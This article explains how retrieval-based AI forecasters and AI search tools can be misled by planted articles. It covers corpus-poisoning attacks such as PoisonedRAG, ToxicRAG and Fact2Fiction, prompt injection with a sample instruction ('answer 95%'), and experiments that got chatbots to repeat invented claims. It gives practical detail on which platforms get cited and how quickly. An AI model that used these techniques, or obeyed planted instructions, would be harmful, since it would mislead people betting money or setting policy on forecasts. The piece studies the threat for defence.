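# Manipulating AI forecasters by planting content in the sources they read

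## How a retrieval-based forecaster turns articles into a probability

AI forecasters are systems built on large language models that estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting its rate in March or a bill passing. A model's training text doesn't cover events after its developer stopped collecting it, so the best forecasters search a collection of documents, read the results and then give a probability. These systems are called retrieval-based forecasters, and the collection they search, which can be anything from a fixed news archive to the open web, is called the corpus. They are vulnerable because other people write the documents. Someone who wants to change a forecast can publish a false report where the system will find it, without needing access to the model. Such a report is called a planted article, and adding documents to a corpus for this purpose is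 called corpus poisoning. How much a planted article affects the forecast depends on the steps between the search and the final probability.

### One question, step by step

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first systems to come near the accuracy of a human crowd. Its models are long out of date, but its sequence of steps is still in use. In November 2023, people on prediction sites were forecasting whether Kevin McCarthy, whom the US House of Representatives had removed as Speaker the month before, would resign his seat by the 30th. The system was given the same question.

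The system first gives GPT-4 the question, some background and the rule for deciding yes or no, and has it write search queries. One prompt has GPT-4 write queries directly, and another has it split the question into sub-questions first, because a direct query about an election, for example, tends to find polls and miss articles about campaign money. The system sends all of these queries, plus the question itself, to two news search services and takes the top ten English-language articles for each query from each service.

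The search can return more than 50 articles, many of them irrelevant. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, reads the title and first 250 words of each and rates its relevance from 1 to 6. The system discards articles rated 3 or below. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, with instructions to keep whatever bears on the question, and the system keeps the 15 most relevant summaries. The rating prompt tells the model to use only the text provided, so a fabricated report of McCarthy's resignation letter would have received a high rating, and no later step checks whether an article is true.

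The model follows a written template to make its forecast. It restates the question, lists reasons for no and for yes, rates the strength of each, weighs them and gives a first probability. It then considers whether that number is overconfident and how often such events happen (the base rate) before giving a final one. One question asked whether McCarthy would resign by a deadline. On the last day, the search had found articles dated November 30 stating that he had announced nothing, but the system still answered 20%. The human crowd was at 1%, and he did not resign in time.

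A language model's forecast can differ a good deal from one run to the next, so the system collects six. Three come from GPT-4 under three versions of the template, and three from a copy of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues trained further on forecasts that beat the crowd. A trimmed mean combines them by halving the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and spreading the removed weight across the other five. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) uses a median instead, in a pipeline otherwise modeled on this one. Both methods smooth out the model's randomness but do little about a false article, since every forecast starts from the same set of summaries.

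### Keeping score

Researchers grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.15 scores 0.15² = 0.0225, and a forecast of 0.85 scores 0.85² = 0.7225, which is about 32 times as high. Planted articles moved one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters from 0.15 to 0.85 on whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30, which it did not do.

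Answering 0.5 to every question earns a Brier score of 0.25, the baseline for an unskilled forecaster. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of the event is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

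On 914 test questions, Halawi and colleagues' system had an average Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). GPT-4 with the system's prompt templates but no news scored 0.206. Adding news articles accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the score to 0.186, and fine-tuning lowered it by the remaining 0.007.

### How the search picks its articles

Halawi and colleagues relied on the ranking of commercial news services. Researchers who keep their own archive have to choose a ranking method, and the two basic ones are keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score. Embedding search, also called "dense retrieval", can find documents that share no words with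 the query. A small neural network turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. The system compares the query's list with each document's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the closest documents. Lu and Zhang take the top 20 by this measure.

Reranking is a second pass over a short list of candidate documents. Another model reads the query together with each candidate and scores the match, and the list is reordered by score. This is slower but more exact than comparing embeddings of the query and document computed separately. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes the common setup in companies as keyword and embedding search merged into one list and then reranked. All of these methods measure how closely a text matches a query, which the text's writer has a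 lot of control over, and none of them measures how reliable the text is.

### Systems with many agents

In later systems, the model does the searching itself. These systems use agents, which are language models that decide what to look up, read the results, and use them to choose the next query. The AIA Forecaster, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025), runs ten such agents on each question. They work independently and often read different things.

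A supervisor agent then reads the ten lines of reasoning, identifies where they disagree and runs its own searches to resolve the disagreements, for instance by looking up a base rate. It produces a new forecast and says how confident it is in the change. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands. This seems to work because of the extra searching. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and reasoned about them did worse than simple averaging because it gave too much weight to outliers. Planted content may still escape the supervisor's searches, since these target disagreements and agents that have all found the same planted article may agree.

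The last step is a statistical correction. Language models hedge toward 0.5, so the AIA Forecaster pushes its answers outward by Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log-odds of the forecast, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by √3. A forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.67, and 0.85 becomes 0.95. On average this helps. It also makes a forecast on the wrong side of one half more wrong, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge, and the formula cannot tell an honest 0.85 from one that a false report produced. They report what each stage does to the Brier score on one set of ForecastBench questions:

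| Stage of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent's forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a much plainer route. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the company told them in January 2026 that it gives its Grok model the question and its standard tools (web search, search of posts on X, and a Python interpreter), collects eight forecasts and averages them. There is no supervisor. Since the tools include X, the corpus includes anything that anyone posts there.

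Both designs retrieve many passages. In the versions Zhang and Stadie rebuilt for their attack experiments, each agent or run can make up to six searches, each returning five passages. Ten agents can therefore retrieve up to 300 passages and eight runs up to 240, counting duplicates. A search this wide misses little, and it is no more likely to miss a planted article than a genuine one.

These systems also use sources other than news. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a Brave web search with Wikipedia, stock prices, economic series from the US Federal Reserve's FRED database and current prediction market prices. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, compares its forecast with the market price where there is one, and a model reviews the forecast if the two differ a lot. An outsider cannot alter a Federal Reserve series by publishing an article,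 so exposure to planted articles will differ by question. It should be highest where the answer depends on news and there is no market price or data series to check the forecast against.

Earlier studies found that search added nothing to the accuracy of AI forecasters. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to poor searching and partly to including the market price in the prompt, since the price already reflects much of the news. In August 2025 they ran the AIA Forecaster on live questions with market prices hidden. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better), and the score without search was worse than answering 0.5 every time would have earned. The sample is small, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. A developer therefore cannot deal with planted articles by turning retrieval off, because a forecaster of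 current events is useless without the news.

### How accurate they are, and who relies on them

The usual benchmark for AI forecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which also collects forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional track records. In January 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 0.017 Brier points, and Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that AI would catch up around November. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's entry was also the first from any AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which most often call for judgment about one-off events. The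 institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard the newer questions are.

Tournaments avoid that problem because everyone answers the same questions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal cup of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, and that AIs also took second and fifth place. In Metaculus's separate summer contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the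 professionals by 12 points, so the average bot is still much worse than the headlines suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that results are also weaker, or at least unproven, on conditional questions, such as what happens to the stock market if a particular party wins.

Some of the older claims need more care because a developer who tests a system on past questions has to hide everything that appeared after the forecast date, and search engines are bad at this. For example, Alur and colleagues describe a question on whether Alphabet's shares would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless query about Google's stock price can return a page that states the answer, even when the search is set to exclude later pages, because dating a web page is hard and publishers update old ones. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Replacing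 the forecast with 0.5 on every question heavily flagged for leakage raised their average score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leakage probably does not explain their result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* is more pessimistic about the field as a whole, arguing that leakage takes many forms and that good test scores may not carry over to real forecasting. Live contests like ForecastBench avoid leakage because the answers are not yet known when the forecasts are made.

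They do not fully answer the second question, partly because of manipulation. A benchmark score measures how well a forecaster does on the news as it comes, and none of these contests includes an attacker trying to mislead the entrants. Lu and Zhang mention a survey of AI forecasting agents, published the same month as their paper, that had no section on adversaries.

People are betting money on these forecasts. The startup FutureSearch bets when its AI's forecast differs from the price on Kalshi, a prediction market that sells event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had grown 6% since June, and that one developer at a rival firm, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Zhang and Stadie state that Bridgewater and xAI both run their systems in production. Astral Codex Ten lists FutureSearch,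 Preseen and the British company Mantic as offering conditional forecasts, which a client would want before choosing a policy.

### Where an outsider can write

An attacker's reach depends on which pages the forecaster's search covers. Commercial search services, which some forecasters use, index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and obscure outlets alongside major newspapers, as Zhang and Stadie note. Anyone can register a domain and publish on it. A press-release wire distributes a customer's text for a fee, and a syndicated feed can copy one item onto many sites, where it may look like several reports. Wikis and forums accept contributions from strangers, though a wiki's editors can undo a false edit. An attacker can also post on a social network that the forecaster searches directly.

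According to Hindustan Times, Mantic's AI relies partly on paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits to include. Neither company appears to be doing this to guard against manipulation.

Planting false evidence is one of four ways to corrupt an automated forecast, and a defense against one may not stop the others. Another is prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model inside a page, such as "answer 95%". It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. A planted article reports an event that did not happen and contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them finds nothing. A human analyst who believed the article would be misled in much the same way.

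Poisoning the training data happens much earlier than planting an article for the forecaster to retrieve. The attacker places false text where a developer will collect it for training. The falsehood then becomes part of the model and can affect its answers for as long as the model is in use. A planted article can influence a model whose training ended long before the article existed, but only while the search returns it.

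Every forecasting question needs a resolution source, which is the publication or measurement that decides its outcome. Someone who tampers with that source can make a sound forecast score badly without influencing the forecaster. A false edit to the web page that settles a question changes the official answer, but it can also mislead any forecaster that reads the page before the question closes.

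## Poisoning the documents that a language model retrieves

Researchers first developed corpus poisoning using questions that already have answers, such as who runs a company or who wrote a theme song. The systems they attacked use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for documents and then use them to answer. Retrieval-based forecasters share this design, so the same attacks should in principle work on them. It is less clear how well they would work, because most published success rates come from conditions that favor the attacker.

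### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Most later studies measure themselves against an attack called PoisonedRAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, assume an attacker who picks some questions, picks a false answer to each, and can add a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model. In one of their examples the question is who the CEO of OpenAI is, and the false answer is Tim Cook. They write the attacker's goal as an optimization problem, which is to choose the planted texts Γ that maximize

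(1/*M*) Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(*Q*ᵢ; *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ ]

Here *D* is the genuine corpus, *Q*ᵢ is one of the *M* target questions, and *R*ᵢ is the false answer the attacker wants for it. *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ) is the set of *k* texts in the combined corpus that the retriever scores as closest to the question. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the model gives the false answer after reading those *k* texts, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the set of planted texts Γ that produces the false answer on the largest share of the target questions.

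This problem is hard to solve directly because the model's internals may be secret, solving it takes a lot of computation even when they aren't, and a text tuned to one model may fail on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions for each planted text. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be among the *k* that the retriever returns. Under the generation condition, the model must give the target answer when it reads the planted text alone. The retrieval condition is necessary, since a text that never reaches the model cannot change its answer. The generation condition is closer to a working assumption, since a text that produces the target answer on its own may fail beside genuine texts that contradict it, and one that fails on its own may succeed when several others repeat it.

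The conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would match it perfectly but give the model no information. Each PoisonedRAG text therefore combines a part that matches the question with a part, written by a language model, that states the false claim. Tests of each part alone show what each contributes. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with a Wikipedia corpus, texts that only repeated the question took every retrieved place but produced the false answer 3% of the time. False passages alone took about half the places and produced the false answer on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions also draw on Wikipedia, false passages alone took nearly every place and produced the false answer every time. A false passage on the right subject, which is roughly what a planted news article is, can evidently be enough without added text to match the question.

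Keeping the retriever secret is weak protection against poisoning. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic because many retrievers are public, can adjust the matching part of the planted text word by word to raise its similarity to the question. An attacker without them has to rely on the wording of the question. In Zou and colleagues' tests, knowing the retriever gave almost no advantage. Both kinds of attacker succeeded on 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. On HotpotQA, the attacker who did not know the retriever did better, at 99% against 94%, possibly because the word changes had damaged the meaning of the other attacker's texts.

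### The original experiments

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on corpora of 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA, and 8.8 million web passages for MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine questions. They drew 100 questions from each dataset, had GPT-4 invent wrong answers, and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, an attacker who did not know the retriever succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. These figures made the attack well known, but they date from early 2024 and come from models that are now long out of date.

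These success rates also depend heavily on the attacker planting as many texts as the retriever returned. Both numbers were five, and on Natural Questions 96% of what the model read was false. When the retriever returned 50 texts, of which about a tenth were false, success on HotpotQA dropped to 41%, which is still high for such a small share of the evidence. Success was also lower against an agent that ran its own searches, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

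An operator would have trouble noticing the attack from routine accuracy checks. On 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3%, and they changed none of its answers.

### Making do with one text

An attacker may not be able to plant five texts on one question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one text per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, keep that limit and present the false answer as an update. Their text states that the old answer was once correct, then gives an invented reason why it no longer is. This attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions against four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), compared with 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG when they restricted it to one text.

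ToxicRAG succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG on Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, even though its planted texts ranked lower in search results. On Natural Questions, a planted text came first for 47% of questions in the ToxicRAG runs and 90% in the PoisonedRAG runs, but ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the questions and PoisonedRAG on 32%. The ranking figures are imprecise because they count any planted text, including one written for a different question. Still, what the text claimed seems to have mattered more than where it ranked.

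The update form also suits forecasting better than it suits the questions Lu and colleagues used. One of those questions was who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and a careful reader should find it odd that archives have reassigned the role. A story that a politician has changed his mind would seem ordinary, since most news is about things that have changed.

Other work tries to make the planted texts look ordinary. Attacks that tune a text word by word tend to garble it, and a filter can catch this by measuring perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is according to a language model. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) instead adds the false claim to a genuine passage on the subject, matching its style and keeping perplexity below a set limit. The resulting texts averaged a perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages and 412.6 for texts from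 Qian's reimplementation of PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity did not separate their own PoisonedRAG texts from genuine ones, so some of the gap may come from the reimplementation. Human readers flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's texts as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones, but the sample of 150 texts of each kind is too small to settle whether readers can tell them apart.

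SilentRetrieval, an attack that plants one text per question, got that text into the top ten results for 84.6% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and the model endorsed the false answer on 57.5%. The attacker needs a retriever's parameters to tune the texts. When Qian tried the tuned texts on five other retrievers, including two commercial ones, the average success rate fell to 39.3%.

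### Opinions and unpredictable queries

Some attacks try to shift the opinion a system expresses, rather than make it state a specific falsehood such as the wrong name for a company's CEO. There is no single false phrase to look for in the answer, and success is a matter of degree. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG among the attacks that steer the emotion or stance of an answer. These attacks are more relevant to forecasting than the factual ones are, because a forecast can also shift by degrees.

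The survey sorts 135 works by where the attacker intervenes, the kind of harm that results, and whether the attacker knows the target queries in advance. Of its 64 attack papers, 31 aim at queries that the attacker cannot foresee, or at extracting unknown material from the corpus. Only 2 of its 56 defense papers address that situation. Forecasting falls somewhere between known and unknown queries. A prediction site publishes a question's exact wording and closing date, but the forecaster writes its own search queries, which an outsider doesn't see. That makes planting harder, but one attack in the survey, MIRAGE, simulates the queries that different kinds of users might type and writes its texts to match.

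Xu and colleagues also count 42 attacks that begin by poisoning the corpus and 4 defenses that protect the corpus by controlling which documents enter it or recording where they came from. Experts selected 132 of the review's papers from 552 eligible ones, so the counts describe a curated sample, but the imbalance is large enough that it probably reflects the field.

A second survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by whether they aim to make answers wrong, make them unfair to a demographic group, or extract private text from the corpus. It also separates attacks on chosen questions from attacks on questions in general, and attackers who know the retriever from those who don't. Under this scheme, planting an article to move one forecast is a targeted attack on accuracy, usually by someone who doesn't know the retriever.

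### Attacks on fact-checking agents

Fact-checking agents search much as AI forecasters do. They break a claim into smaller questions, look for evidence on each, and combine the findings into a verdict. Halawi and colleagues' forecaster also splits its question before searching. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked two such fact-checking agents, DEFAME and InFact, using real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged.

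One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A generic planted text might quote a friend of Connery's who confirms the letter. An agent that searches for where the story first appeared probably won't retrieve that text, because it does little to answer the question. The search instead leads to Scoopertino, a site that publishes satirical Apple news. Answering that one sub-question correctly can lead the agent to the right verdict even if planted texts have made it answer others wrongly.

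For each claim, He and colleagues planted texts equal in number to 8% of the genuine documents, or about 66 texts on average. PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of verdicts in a simple system that searched for the whole claim, 42.4% in DEFAME, and 45.3% in InFact.

This protection failed against Fact2Fiction, an attack designed for agents. The attack guesses the agent's sub-questions, plants texts on each, and keeps the false answers consistent with one another. It also uses the agent's explanation of its original verdict to identify the evidence that verdict relied on. Anyone can get such an explanation from a public service, and He and colleagues give Grok's account on X as an example. At the same 8%, the attack reversed 63.6% of DEFAME's verdicts and 59.9% of InFact's, so both did worse than the simple system had under the generic attack.

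The attack also worked with far fewer texts. At 1%, or about eight per claim, planted texts made up only a quarter of what InFact retrieved but still reversed 46.0% of its verdicts. That fell to 33.6% when the attacker spread the texts evenly over the sub-questions instead of using the explanation to pick the important ones. A forecaster that publishes its reasoning gives away similar information, because an attacker can read its reasons for a low probability and plant texts that contradict them. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

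### How far the success rates carry over

The four main studies differ so much in their set-ups that their success rates cannot be ranked against each other:

| Study | Planted texts per question or claim | Genuine texts in the corpus | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | False answer appears in the output | 91–99% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Language model judges the answer | 61–91% |
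| Qian | 1 | 361,000 and 8.8 million | Language model judges the answer | 55–58% |
| He and colleagues | About 8 to 66 | 823 per claim on average | Verdict reversed | 42–64% |

All four put their planted texts directly into the index. Lu and colleagues say their study doesn't address whether a real system would give an attacker that access. On the open web, the attacker also has to get a search engine to index the page and rank it above competing ones, and search engines don't rank by similarity alone.

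An attack's success also depends on the size of the corpus, and ToxicRAG was tested on a tiny one. Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages that belonged to their test questions, which on Natural Questions meant 115 to 127 passages instead of 2.7 million. Adding 100 planted texts made nearly half of that corpus false. Success was highest there and lowest on MS-MARCO, where about 1% was false, although the question sets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues disclose the small corpus and say they ran each test once. In Qian's direct test of corpus size, SilentRetrieval's success fell from 59.8% to 41.5% as the corpus grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million. Most of the planted texts still reached the top ten, but alongside stronger genuine passages.

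The measured success rate also depends on how a study defines success. If "Tim Cook" is the false answer and a study searches the output for it, "It is not Tim Cook" counts as a success for the attacker. Zou and colleagues checked by hand and found that this made little difference, probably because their models were rarely given a genuine text that disputed the false one. It made more difference when Qian reran PoisonedRAG with one planted text per question. A text search gave a success rate of 64.3%, while a language model judging whether the answer endorsed the false claim gave 48.2%. The original figure was 97%, with five planted texts per question. Using fewer texts probably explains most of the drop. A more resistant model is unlikely to explain it, because Zou and colleagues had also reached 97% with Llama 2 7B, and Qian used the chat version of that model.

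Short factual questions are also easier to attack than the many searches a forecaster runs. Forecasters routinely reword their questions, and SilentRetrieval's false answer persisted through three rewordings of the question in only 38.9% of cases.

### When the answer is a probability

All of these differences suggest that the benchmark figures overstate the danger to forecasters. Others point the other way. An attack on a factual question either produces the false answer or fails, but a forecast can move part of the way, and someone with a bet or a policy at stake may gain from turning 0.40 into 0.55. PoisonedRAG's indicator has no way to count that. A better measure for forecasts is the average movement in the attacker's direction:

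(1/*M*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ [ *f*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ) − *f*(*Q*ᵢ; *D*) ]

where *f* is the forecast and *d*ᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants it higher and −1 if lower. Since forecasts vary from run to run, a researcher needs repeated runs with and without the planted texts to tell a small movement from chance.

The fact-checking results give some idea of how much of an attack's effect a yes-or-no count misses. When Fact2Fiction planted about eight texts per claim, InFact gave a wrong verdict on 65.3% of claims. It reversed its verdict on 46.0% and switched to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" on the other 19%. He et al. count those switches as failed reversals, but a forecaster that became similarly uncertain would have moved its probability toward the middle.

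Averaging also allows an attack that sways only some of the agents to change the combined forecast. If ten agents each forecast 0.20 and a planted article moves two of them to 0.80, the average rises to 0.32, while the median and a majority vote on yes or no stay the same.

A wrong answer about who runs a company can be identified immediately, but a forecast can't be scored until its question closes, and the manipulation may even improve the score. If a planted article raises a forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 and the event then happens for unrelated reasons, the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.09. Detecting the manipulation requires comparing the forecast with the one the system would have made without the article. The article itself is easier to check, because a report that a senator has resigned is already true or false when it appears.

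When forecasting, the model also has less knowledge to check a planted text against. About 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model relied on what it had learned in training. A model can't have learned in training whether a central bank will cut its rate next March. It may know how often central banks cut rates, which should help it discount a surprising prediction, but this is little help against a planted report that the cut has already happened. Genuine articles can still contradict the report if they exist and the search finds them.

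## Getting planted pages found by AI search

On the open web, a planted page can fail at several steps that the corpus-poisoning studies left out. A crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, has to find it. The search engine has to index and rank it, and the AI system has to choose it from the results and use its content. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from studies of AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which search the web and write an answer with links to their sources. These tools search and read much like a retrieval-based forecaster, although they weren't asked for a probability in any of these studies.

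### From publication to answer

Whether a crawler finds a page depends largely on the site. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 pages, each containing a harmless invented claim that appeared nowhere else online. They put 20 on a site more than six years old, where Google indexed new pages within two days. They put another 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for crawlers to discover. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim.

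The planted pages turned up in 31% of all trials, and in 42.3% of trials for pages that were on the old site or submitted by hand. Those two groups made up 41 of the 56 pages, so the other 15, which were left for crawlers to discover, must have turned up in almost none of their trials. Publishing on a new site and waiting seems to fail nearly every time, at least over the period of the test.

Ranking and selection also favor certain sites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI search tools, six of them Chinese, the same questions and recorded which sites each tool cited. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% to 70.8% of the citations, depending on the tool. Ordinary users could publish on most of the top sites, and 15 of the 22 publishing platforms they tried had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

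They also wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places. One article in each pair went on a platform the tools often cited, and the other on a platform the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first every time. On the best of the rarely cited platforms, no tool picked up an article until there were 20. On a self-hosted blog, 40 articles went uncited for a week. An attacker therefore can't easily make up for a rarely cited site by publishing more articles.

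AI search tools differ in how quickly they cite new pages. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published articles about an invented concept on nine platforms. The fastest tools cited them within a day, ChatGPT took about four days, and the slowest took more than five. An attacker would therefore struggle to influence a forecasting question that closes tomorrow, but would have plenty of time for one that closes in a month.

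A tool can also cite a page without using its content. Over the first week, across the invented concept and two other topics, the tools cited a planted article in 17.5% of 1,004 answers, but the articles' distinctive phrases and figures appeared in only 7.5%. Neither rate fully measures how planted pages affect a forecaster, because a page can influence a probability without leaving a link or a recognizable phrase in the output.

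Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove it from AI search answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and some tools were still citing them four days later, probably from stored copies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search agents share fetched pages across accounts, so a copy fetched for one user may also reach another.

### Generative engine optimization

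Businesses want AI search tools to mention them, and they have developed methods for writing and placing pages to that end. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named this practice generative engine optimization (GEO). They took the top five Google results for each question, had a language model edit one of them, and gave all five to GPT-3.5 to write an answer with citations. They then measured how much of the answer came from the edited page:

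visibility of page *c* = Σ |*s*| e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) / (total words in the answer)

The sum covers the sentences that cite page *c*. |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its position, and *n* is the number of sentences. Earlier sentences count for more. Aggarwal and colleagues rescaled the scores so that those for each answer's sources add up to 100%.

| Edit to the page | Visibility | Change |
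|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Add citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

The claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% comes from these results. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects that as a general claim because the figure is the best result on one measure in one set-up. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes the lack of confidence intervals. Its own estimates of how often a tool cites a site commonly had intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide. The experiment also started with a page that Google already ranked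 in the top five, so it did not test whether GEO gets a page found.

Some of the advice may also be out of date. Guerra and colleagues compared pages that ChatGPT's search retrieved with pages it didn't. Pages with statistics had about twice the odds of retrieval, which agrees with the older result. Fluent prose was associated with lower odds of both retrieval and citation, although it had raised visibility by 28% in 2023. The new findings are only correlations, because the researchers didn't edit the pages.

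Because the visibility scores add up to 100%, the five pages can't all gain at once. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to every source, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. They present this as a benefit for small publishers, but it would equally help a planted page that barely made it into the results.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how pages rewritten by different GEO methods compete on the live web. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, one original and five rewritten by different methods. The six products had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. When asked to rank them, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok put the page rewritten by a method called CORE first for 66% to 76% of brands. The other five pages, including the original, each came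 first for about 5% to 7% on average. If the rewriting had made no difference, each page would have come first about 17% of the time. Most of the methods therefore gave no advantage when competing pages were also optimized.

CORE's lead may not carry over to other models, because Kong and colleagues tuned its pages using ChatGPT's rankings. When they gave the same text directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original. They gave the search tools the page addresses, so this experiment didn't test whether the tools would find the pages either.

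### Invented champions and concepts

To get AI tools to call him a champion hot-dog eater, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked tech journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. He described the experiment in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* in February 2026. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so his page had little competition.

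Ron Stoner got several chatbots to name him world champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, which as far as he knows has no world championship. He registered a domain for $12, published a press release there claiming he had won, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the press release. He wrote both sources, so their apparent agreement was circular reporting. By his account the Wikipedia edit had stood since early 2025, and it was gone within minutes of his publishing the story. An edit can evidently last a long time when nobody has reason to check it.

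Neither man reports a systematic count of failures. Liu and colleagues do, and their results were much weaker when the topic wasn't wholly invented or when the user wanted a recommendation:

| Topic | Tools that cited a planted article within seven days | Answers citing one, after a tool's first citation | Answers containing its distinctive claims, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
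| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

DeepSeek cited none of the articles during that week. Existing articles on a subject probably make a planted one less likely to be cited, but the three topics also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. They then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products. Nine reached at least one tool, and the typical topic reached about half the tools, but few reached all of them.

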